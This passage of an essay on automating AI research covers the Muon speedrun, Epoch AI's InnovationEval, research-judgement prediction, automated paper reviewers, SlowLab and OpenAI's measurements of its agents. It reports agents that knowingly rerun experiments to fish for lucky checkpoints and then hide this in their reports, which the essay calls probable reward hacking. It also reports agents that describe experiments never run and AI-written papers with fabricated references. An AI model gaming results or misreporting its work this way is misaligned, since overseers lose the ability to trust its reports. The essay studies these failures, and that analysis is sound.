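The speedrun's best-known success is Muon, an optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual one, AdamW, calculates a separate adjustment for each weight. Muon treats many of the weights as matrices, or tables of numbers, and balances each update so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Muon set the contest's third record, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning software project, reports that speedrun training was 35% faster with Muon than with AdamW.

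At first, Muon's advantage shrank in larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot, identifies two causes. The first was that some weights grew too large over a long training run, which the researchers saw when they trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens. To counter this, they added a standard correction that keeps pulling weights towards zero.

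The second problem was the size of the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, Muon's typical change to a weight is proportional to

1 ÷ √(the larger of A and B)

A matrix whose longer side is 1,024 gets updates of about 0.031, and one whose longer side is 16,384 gets updates of about 0.008, so large matrices learned too slowly. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by the square root of the longer side, which cancels the effect of matrix size.

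With both corrections, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same performance in their tests. Moonshot used it to train a model with 16 billion weights and later used a variant for Kimi K2. Another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, used Muon for GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, 6,000 times as many as the speedrun's original model.

Careful researchers still disagree about how much Muon speeds up training, even for models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up from Muon and similar optimisers fell from 1.4 times with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion weights when researchers adjust the settings correctly for each size. Zhipu AI's decision to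 use Muon suggests that it expected a worthwhile benefit at full size, but doesn't show how large a benefit it expected.

The small contest produced the idea quickly and with little compute, but making it work at scale took larger experiments and a good understanding of why the benefit had shrunk.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A small experiment can also underestimate how much an idea helps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had reduced the computation needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested many of those methods on small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold. The total was still below a hundredfold after they added published estimates for methods they hadn't tested.

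They think the missing gains came mainly from methods that help more as models grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and about 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the amount of computation used in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain.

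The other change was in how companies divided computing between larger models and more text. An earlier rule recommended too little text, partly because researchers had derived it from small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it gave another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

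These figures rely on a very long extrapolation, since Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million weights. They also accept that better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact size of the gain. It could affect takeoff speed, because a shortage of computing power would make some ideas harder to discover as well as to use.

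The transformer would have been easy to spot, because it was already much better in small tests and its lead grew across the sizes tested. A method that starts out worse is harder to find. As an illustration, its gain might follow

gain = 0.8 × (computation ÷ computation in the smallest test)^0.1

In the smallest test, the gain is 0.8, so the new method looks worse than the old one. The gain reaches 1, where the two methods are equal, at about ten times the computation, then 1.27 at a hundred times and about 3.2 at a million times. A company that tests only the smallest size would discard the new method, but testing three sizes could reveal the trend. Noise makes the trend harder to measure, and testing several sizes doesn't help if the benefit appears suddenly above the largest size the company can afford to test.

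Conversely, Brunborg's hints may help a small model predict common phrases that a large model already predicts well. The hints can improve a speedrun result whether or not they help a large model, because the speedrun's target is a fixed error on a small training budget.

### How far the comparison with robotics goes

Proxy experiments and robot simulators both replace a slow test with a faster one, and both can favour the wrong solution. A change tuned to an error of exactly 3.28 is like a robot policy that exploits a mistake in the simulated physics. Testing an idea at several model sizes is also somewhat like varying the friction and weight of a simulated robot, since an idea that works across a range of conditions is more likely to work outside that range.

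A small training run is real training, whereas a robot simulator only imitates the physical world. The small run uses the same mathematics as a large one, and often the same text, so researchers only have to work out how the result changes with size, not whether the physics was modelled correctly. They can measure that change in steps by training progressively larger models, but a robot policy usually goes straight from the simulator to the physical world. The policy usually performs worse after that move, while a training method can become more valuable as models grow.

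The final test is easier to repeat in robotics. Xue and colleagues could run 59 real trials in a row on their humanoid robot and count the failures. METR notes that a company may need to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can accurately measure how a new method affects its largest models. The company can't repeat that test dozens of times to average out the noise, or run it for every promising idea, so most of its feedback has to come from smaller models.

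## Inventing a new training method

The speedrun has a fixed target, and entrants can approach it through many small adjustments. To invent a new training method, a researcher has to find an idea, make it work and show that the improvement isn't luck. In October 2026, Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can do all three without help.

### Rediscovering a published method

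*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the test turns a published discovery into a task. Epoch AI chose a recent paper that the models hadn't seen, gave each agent a strong existing method as a baseline, and asked for a new post-training technique that would score better. (Post-training covers everything a company does to a language model after pre-training, including RL.) Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Because someone has already solved the problem, the task is known to be possible, and the published result shows how large an improvement to expect. SWE-bench makes tasks from old bugs in much the same way.

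*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). When a model fails a problem, SDPO gives it information about what went wrong, such as an error message, along with any successful attempt it made at the same problem. The model then recalculates how likely each token in its failed answer is given this information, and training shifts it towards the tokens that became more likely.

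Unlike GRPO, SDPO calculates a separate advantage for each token:

advantage = log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 40% to 10%, the advantage is log(0.25), or about −1.4. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. SDPO therefore addresses the credit assignment problem and gets more than Ord's one bit from each attempt. On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

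### What the agents found

Neither agent came close to that improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all, although Fable 5 had closed more than twice as much of the gap to the human record as Sol had in Prime Intellect's speedrun contest.

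Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO", but its report didn't mention the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's result, so knowing the right idea wasn't enough to reproduce it.

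This is only one task, and the models made few attempts at it. Epoch AI also compared the agents with the paper, not with people who had 3,000 GPU-hours and the same starting code. The paper is a demanding standard, because published papers are usually the successes among many projects. Many human teams with the same budget would presumably fail to match it too.

Companies have since replaced all of these models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to expand and repeat the test.

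Other tests in late 2026 suggest that the difficulty isn't specific to SDPO. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents get 12 hours and H100 GPUs, and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

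### Were the agents short of experiments?

Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions and tool use took about six hours each on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If InnovationEval's runs cost about the same, the budget would cover

3,000 ÷ 24 = 125 full runs

That is plenty for exploring ideas but not for testing each one thoroughly. The paper compares methods on five subjects with two starting models, which takes ten runs per method. With ten runs per test, an agent could test 12 ideas once each or 4 ideas three times each.

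If an agent stopped every run after an hour, it could test 75 ideas on the same budget, not counting the time needed to start and validate each run. The paper gives results after both one hour and five hours of training, so we can check how well early results predict later ones. Averaged over the ten comparisons, SDPO led GRPO by about 8 percentage points after one hour and by between 3 and 4 after five. The agent would therefore have picked the right method but overestimated the gain. Individual comparisons were much less reliable, since in four of the ten, the method that was ahead after one hour was behind after five.

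Waiting wasn't a serious obstacle either. With 32 GPUs, an agent could run eight experiments at once and finish all 125 in about four days.

The agents' own behaviour is better evidence that they weren't short of experiments. Both used part of their budget to repeat nearly identical runs when they could have tested other ideas. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton built another agent system and gave it two research questions from recent papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The team asked the papers' authors to grade its work. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the system ran hundreds of experiments within days but left much of its time and computing unused. It committed to a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when a method failed. The authors gave it 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other. Some researchers blame the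 software around the model and think tighter controls would solve part of the problem.

### Why a good idea can look like a bad one

An agent could easily draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate result. For example, Hübotter and colleagues tested several versions of SDPO on the programming problems, but measured them at slightly different points in training, so small differences between the versions mean little.

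| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| SDPO, showing the model only error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| SDPO, showing it only a successful attempt | 42.6% |
| SDPO, showing it both | 48.3% |
| SDPO, with nothing to steady the version of the model that rereads answers | 36.1% |
| SDPO, keeping that version close to the original model | 50.6% |

Each kind of feedback does little alone, and most of the gain comes from combining them. An agent that tests one change at a time and keeps only what helps, as Karpathy's autoresearch does, could discard both. An agent that had the whole idea but left out the stabilizing step would do worse than the baseline. Fable 5.1's experiments could have failed for a similar reason, in which case it needed to find the fault instead of abandoning the method.

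A proxy experiment on a smaller model could also have been misleading. SDPO relies on the model's ability to recognise its own mistakes, and small models are bad at this. In one family of models, SDPO did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion weights and better at 7 billion, so a researcher who tried it only on the smallest model would have rejected it.

More GPU-hours would help with these problems, because an agent could test more combinations and larger models. But it would still have to work out why a run failed and decide whether the idea deserved another try. The InnovationEval results suggest that difficulty with these judgments limited agents more than the compute required for each run, though there were too few attempts to be sure.

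### Fishing for a lucky result

Fable 5 and Sol repeated runs to get more chances at a high score by luck, rather than to average the results, which would have been good practice. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Both agents' work records show that they knew this would inflate their results.

On the programming problems, repeated runs of the same version of SDPO typically varied by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. With a variation of 1.3 points, the best of ten runs of a useless method would typically beat its own average by

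1.54 × 1.3 ≈ 2 points

The best of ten random results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about a quarter of SDPO's 7.6-point gain. The best of ten reruns of a useless method could therefore appear to achieve more than the 15% that Sol actually achieved.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also mistook lucky runs for progress in METR's speedrun study, but Fable 5 and Sol recognised the problem and continued anyway. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

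The agents' reports made the problem hard to see. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol didn't mention reruns at all. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Most of the statements in the reports were true, so a reader could have checked them one by one and still believed that the agents had succeeded.

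Other evaluators have had similar trouble. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news story, describes a test of nine agents on open questions from US national laboratories. An integrity check failed 114 of 135 papers, and several agents described experiments they had never run. The Princeton system, however, noticed its own fabrications and didn't exploit its scoring.

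### The price of checking a report

A misleading report makes an attempt more expensive to score, because someone has to examine the code and the record of experiments. If this takes a researcher eight hours, each check costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR used for human work on the speedrun. The experiments cost $6,000 if GPU time is $2 an hour, so checking adds 20% to the cost.

The researchers' time is harder to supply than the money. A single training update that used 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, as Alibaba's did, would require 512 checks, which would take one person about two years.

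A company could automate much of this. It could ignore the agent's report, take the final code and run it again from the start. Five fresh runs would use 120 GPU-hours, or 4% of the agent's budget, and could finish in six hours if they ran at the same time. Comparing them with five runs of the baseline would leave an uncertainty of about

1.3 × √(2 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.8 points

A gain as large as SDPO's would be easy to distinguish from luck. A gain of 1.1 points, 15% as large, might still be luck, but the errors would be random, and RL works fairly well despite random errors. The agent would no longer benefit from searching for a lucky run, because it couldn't choose which of the fresh runs counted.

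Fresh runs can't show whether a method is new. Astra's partial copy of SDPO would legitimately pass this check, and training would then reward the model for recalling a paper. Engineers can't remove a paper from a trained model as easily as they can delete later commits from a repository. Hübotter and colleagues published the SDPO paper in January 2026, and models that had learned it were available by October. A task built from a published discovery may therefore test invention for less than a year. AI companies could instead build tasks from their own unpublished results, as long as they kept those results out of the model's training data.

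### Practising on smaller versions

Training on whole attempts at InnovationEval would be very expensive, even with automatic checking. One update with 512 attempts would use about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly $3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Each attempt would take about four days on 32 GPUs. In that time, a model updated at Alibaba's pace would have changed about 60 times.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a much smaller task. An agent has 10 hours and a single H100 GPU to turn a base language model into a more useful one, and it doesn't have to invent a method. With the same 512 attempts per update, each update would use 5,120 GPU-hours, or about $10,000. A ten-hour attempt would arrive about six updates late, within the limit of eight that Taylor described.

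Models are improving quickly at this smaller task. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark quotes the researchers' finding that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in roughly six months. Practicing it could teach an agent to set up training runs, find faults and stop runs that aren't working. Those skills would have helped the models that already knew about SDPO.

The GPU time needed rises steeply again when the model being trained is closer in size to the ones companies sell. OpenRSI is a project that builds research tasks from published model-development work. One of its tasks, post-training a 122-billion-weight model, takes 20,864 H100-hours per run. That is about seven times the GPU time each agent had for its entire search in InnovationEval.

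## Judging which research to pursue

Epoch AI told its agents what kind of method to look for, and a published paper had already shown that such a method existed. Researchers usually have to decide for themselves which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Patel's objection to Greenblatt was about this skill, which researchers call research judgement or research taste.

### Why the feedback is so slow

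Suppose a company has ten possible research directions and enough staff for two. It may wait years to learn whether its two choices were good, and it never learns what the other eight would have produced. It also tries each direction only once, so GRPO would have no second attempt to compare with the first.

Even a long career provides few results to learn from. A researcher who spends two years on each direction sees 20 outcomes in 40 years. If six of them succeed, the success rate is 30%, but chance alone typically moves that figure by about ten percentage points:

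√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10

Twenty outcomes are therefore too few to distinguish good judgement from moderately good luck.

### A century to recognise a good idea

In June 2026, Patel discussed this problem with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. Their main example was group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree (those whose highest power is x⁴) and wanted one for the fifth. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the known formulas depended on symmetry. For example, there are 24 ways to rearrange the letters in ab + cd, but they give only three different expressions: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. Mathematicians can use this to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. Lagrange couldn't extend the trick to the fifth degree, but he had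 found the right way to think about the problem.

About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois, still a teenager, began to study the underlying symmetries. He tried several times to publish his work, but it was incomplete and hard to follow, and reviewers rejected it. He died after a duel, and years later Joseph Liouville saw something valuable in his notes. Roughly two decades after that, Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory. In the twentieth century, Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

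Patel suggests that it could have taken a hundred years to check whether group theory was a productive idea. A grader that rewarded solving the famous problem of the quintic equation would have given Abel full marks and Galois almost none, because Abel had already settled it. Human reviewers at the time would also have given Galois a low score. RL based on either grader would have discouraged Galois's work, which was more important.

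Galois's case is extreme. Sanderson notes that people could tell right away that Einstein's general relativity was a good theory. Galois's unclear writing and early death also caused some of the delay, which an AI that reads every manuscript carefully might have shortened. But the AI couldn't have tested the use of group theory in particle physics before particle physics existed.

Sanderson doubts that anyone can build a benchmark for good conjectures and instead expects to notice progress in how mathematicians talk about working with AI. One possible substitute for a benchmark is to reward theories that explain a lot with few concepts. Another is to let a model extend a library of computer-checked mathematics for years without supervision, though the computer would confirm only that each new theorem was true, not that it was interesting.

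Patel also thinks there is no single correct rule for choosing research. Einstein's conviction that the laws of physics should be the same for every observer led to relativity, but his dislike of chance made him resist quantum mechanics. A company could give copies of a model different convictions and let each pursue its own programme. It would see results from directions that a single researcher would have rejected. Each added direction raises the cost, so the company would still have to choose which ones to pursue.

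### Learning from results that already exist

Researchers have already tested thousands of ideas, so a model can practise its judgement by predicting which of two ideas worked better. It gets its score at once because the results are already known.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. Each paper had compared its two methods on at least three benchmarks, and the method that won on more of them counted as better. The researchers removed the results from the descriptions, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a program that searched earlier papers. The system picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without this training, GPT-4.1 with the search program scored about 52%.

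They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 difficult pairs about language models, with five researchers judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin toss. The system was right on 29 (64.4%), but with so few pairs, some of the difference could be luck. The best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right 60% of the time.

The most realistic test used 35 unpublished ideas, about half of them AI-generated. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system predicted the result correctly in 21 of 33 comparisons between an idea and an existing method. The sample is small, but even a modest improvement over guessing is useful when testing an idea takes more than two weeks of work.

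The system's accuracy on published papers probably overstates how good its judgement is. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so the training data contain few of the plausible failures that a research department has to avoid. The system also seems to rely partly on superficial features. Wen and colleagues tested 289 of them, such as how specialised an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't.

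A later study found clearer signs that models learn fashion. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to predict which of two methods did better on a public leaderboard. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Most of that advantage disappeared on recent work from other fields, though this second test also included closer contests. None of their models reached 50% on it, and GPT-5 scored 46% without special training. Random guessing would score only 25%, because a model had to give the same correct answer when the two ideas swapped places.

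All but one of the trained models strongly favoured the newer idea in the easiest pairs. One version came to justify some choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. This preference works well on old papers because newer methods often do score higher, but it doesn't help a company choose between two equally new ideas.

### Keeping a record of failures

A company's own records can include the failures that journals and conferences leave out. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Amazon, used 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 some of the results and asked it to predict how much other changes would help.

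A score of 1 meant the model's ranking matched the real one perfectly, and 0 meant there was no relationship between them. Giving the model past results from the same project raised its average score from 0.51 to 0.77. When it had to choose 3 experiments out of 16, those results also reduced the improvement it missed by 58% on average. Results from other projects helped less, raising the average score from 0.63 to 0.73. In a longer test with a budget of 24 experiments, records from the same project increased the best improvement found by 15.8%.

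Records of past experiments mattered more than the choice of model. On one project, the weakest of 13 models ranked changes better with records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). More reasoning raised Opus 5's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, but adding records raised it to 0.89 even with little reasoning. At least for this kind of judgement, a company can therefore pay for experiments once and reuse the records for every later prediction. The experiments used 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 per experiment, which would cost roughly $340,000 at $2 an hour.

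Old results can also mislead. Variants of Muon, the optimiser from the speedrun, had mostly helped in other projects, so a simple statistical method predicted that one would help nanochat too. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse without seeing any records.

These experiments all changed an existing recipe and ended with a benchmark score. The predictions can help an agent decide which change to test next, but not when to abandon the recipe or study something else.

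### Learning taste from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach a broader kind of judgement. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and used RL to train models to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The models saw only titles, abstracts and dates. The best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after the training period. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved at judging mathematics and physics papers.

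The improvement held up when both papers came from the same research group or covered similar topics, so the model hadn't simply learned which groups and subjects were popular. But it also predicted with 86.3% accuracy which papers received more attention online, so it may have partly learned what gets noticed. Some important papers attract few citations at first, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and Galois's work would have lost nearly every comparison for decades.

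They then used a smaller trained judge to grade research ideas proposed by another model. The judge compared each idea with the others in its group, and the reward was the share of comparisons the idea won. A panel of three leading language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. Training with a judge that had never seen the citation data achieved 73.0%, so most of the improvement came from something other than what the judge learned from citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the ideas may have become more appealing to language models without becoming better.

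A model can learn from decades of old papers in a few days, but none of their results show what would have happened if it had pursued its own ideas. Finding that out requires running new experiments and waiting for their results.

### Reviewers that read only the paper

Automated reviewers could score a project as soon as an agent has written it up, years before citations accumulate. One of the best known is part of the AI Scientist, a system developed by the company Sakana AI and several universities. The system proposes ideas, runs machine-learning experiments, writes papers and reviews them.

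*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the first version's reviewer predicted human decisions on 500 conference papers with 70% accuracy. But *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that in a small independent test, the reviewer rejected nine out of ten human-written papers, including four that people had accepted.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a newer reviewer that combines five reviews into one decision. On papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those that people had rejected and rejected 17% of those that people had accepted. By Gupta and Joshi's formula,

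J = 1 − 0.52 − 0.17 = 0.31

so a model would learn at about a third of the normal speed if the errors were random. Human reviewers did no better in an experiment that compared two committees' decisions on the same papers. They accepted 17% of the papers the other committee had rejected and rejected 52% of those it had accepted, which also gives 0.31. Peer review is a noisy grader whether people or models do it. The automated reviewer is more generous, however, so a model in training would more often earn rewards for weak papers.

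The AI Scientist also wrote the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The paper, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), reported a failed attempt to make an older kind of neural network generalise better. The workshop invited interesting negative results and accepted 70% of submissions. Three reviewers gave the paper an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's threshold, and the researchers then withdrew it as planned. The system's two other submissions fell short, and the researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

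People had chosen those three papers, checking that each fitted the workshop's topic, had working code and was correctly formatted. Wen and colleagues put the original number of candidates at 256. The workshop result is therefore evidence that the system could produce an acceptable paper, but not that it could identify which of its papers were acceptable.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested automated review on a larger scale. In their ResearchArena project, three AI agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics. An existing automated reviewer scored each paper without seeing the code or data behind it. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as typical human submissions to a top conference.

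The reviewer was a poor judge of human papers too. It gave accepted conference papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. Given how much its scores varied, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it couldn't be trusted alone. They had AI reviewers examine the code and experimental logs as well, and then inspected every paper themselves.

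| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score after checking code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

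None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Giving Codex more powerful GPUs didn't improve its scores, which fits Epoch AI's finding that computing power wasn't the main limit on agents. Companies have since released stronger models, which may fabricate less. But a model trained on scores from a reviewer that sees only the paper could raise its score more by polishing its writing than by running another experiment.

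Checking the evidence removes much of the saving. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 to produce, or $9 each, but two researchers had to inspect every one. If each researcher spent an hour on a paper at $150 an hour, checking it would cost $300, more than thirty times as much as producing it.

### Practising on a simulated year

Outside computing, a single experiment can take months. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biology and medicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In such fields, good judgement includes deciding how to use a few slow experiments.

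*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests this skill by having an agent manage four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. For each crop, the agent chooses six settings, including temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of artificial light. A crop takes 180 days, so there is time for about two in each compartment. The agent can't change the settings after planting, and it learns the profit only at the end of the crop. During the year, it can read sensors, abandon a crop, or leave a compartment empty and plant it later. Finally, it recommends one set of settings, which the simulator tests with weather from three other years.

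Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models on 48 sites whose crop varieties, buildings and prices differed and weren't directly visible to the models. They compared the models with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that predicts the results of untried settings and picks the ones most likely to bring a worthwhile improvement. The table shows average profit in euros per square metre.

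| | Starting recommendation | After a year of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical method | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

The statistical method started from a standard grower's setting, which earned 29.34 without any experiments. After a year of experiments, only GLM earned more, and not by a meaningful amount.

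The models hardly used the sensors. In at least 94% of campaigns, they waited for the first crops to finish before planting any more, so no mid-season reading could affect a later planting. They abandoned a crop in only one of 288 campaigns. This may have reduced their earnings only a little, because the statistical method, which did use the readings to choose mid-season plantings, earned slightly more when it ran without them (34.34).

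Ding and Feng think the models fell behind mainly because of where they started and what they chose to try. Other methods applied to the same results didn't produce significantly better recommendations, so misreading the final evidence wasn't the main problem either.

However, the statistical method had a large head start because it had the standard setting and information from 788 earlier simulated crops. In a pilot, a plain version without these advantages ended 7.30 euros below the standard setting, so the researchers replaced it. The comparison is therefore between one specialized method and three general-purpose models, and a language model with the same information might do much better.

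SlowLab provides even less evidence about the strongest models. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, and none of the three models cost more than about 8 cents per campaign. A stronger model might stagger its plantings or choose better settings from the start. The gap also depends on the simulator, which Ding and Feng haven't calibrated to a real greenhouse. When they assumed that more heat flowed through the side walls, MiMo matched the statistical method and GLM nearly did.

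The simulation could be useful for training because sixteen simulated years would cost less than $1.50 in model fees. A company could run many attempts from the same starting point and compare them, which is impossible with a real research programme. A model might learn when to wait and how to spread a few experiments over a year. But it would still be choosing among six settings that someone else had selected, whereas Lagrange's contribution was to notice that symmetry mattered.

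## What AI companies report from their own research departments

SlowLab and the other tests use purpose-built tasks. AI companies can also observe their agents in ordinary work, where researchers choose the tasks and need the results. OpenAI published measurements of its own research department in September and November 2026, and METR published a study of Anthropic's. These figures cover real projects, but most count what agents do, which is easier to measure than what they contribute.

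### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that until June, the agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI concluded that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

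OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Researchers were also asking their colleagues for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions.

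The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents may have caused some of this increase, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period. With 60% more computing power, the same number of researchers could run 60% more experiments of the same size without help from agents. Researchers could also run more experiments by making each one smaller.

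OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded by having an AI classifier examine their work sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### Half of the shorter tasks, without help

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) updated these measurements. Agents now completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that this figure counts work done without human help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model to produce answers. Some researchers were using up to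 $23,000 worth of computing a day for agents.

Slow feedback doesn't explain this pattern well. Inference code is fairly easy to score, because an engineer can compare its output with that of a slower version and time both. Easy scoring makes a skill easier to train, but agents still do this work badly, perhaps because the code has to suit particular hardware or because a small change can affect a large system.

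The 46% covers only tasks that people chose to delegate. A researcher who has seen agents fail at inference code may stop asking them to write it, which would raise the success rate without making the agents better. When agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, so the success rate can rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

METR (2026) encountered a related problem in a productivity study that sometimes required programmers to work without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, for fear of having to do them without it. The study therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most. OpenAI's researchers have no such reason to leave out these tasks, so their choices are more likely to make agents look good, at least at any one moment.

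OpenAI's September success rates also leave out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 uncertain results. The published success rate would be

40 ÷ (40 + 30) ≈ 57%

although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The missing tasks probably include a lot of exploratory research, since it's easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis reached the right conclusion. If so, the success rates are least informative about the work whose feedback is hardest to get.

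### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

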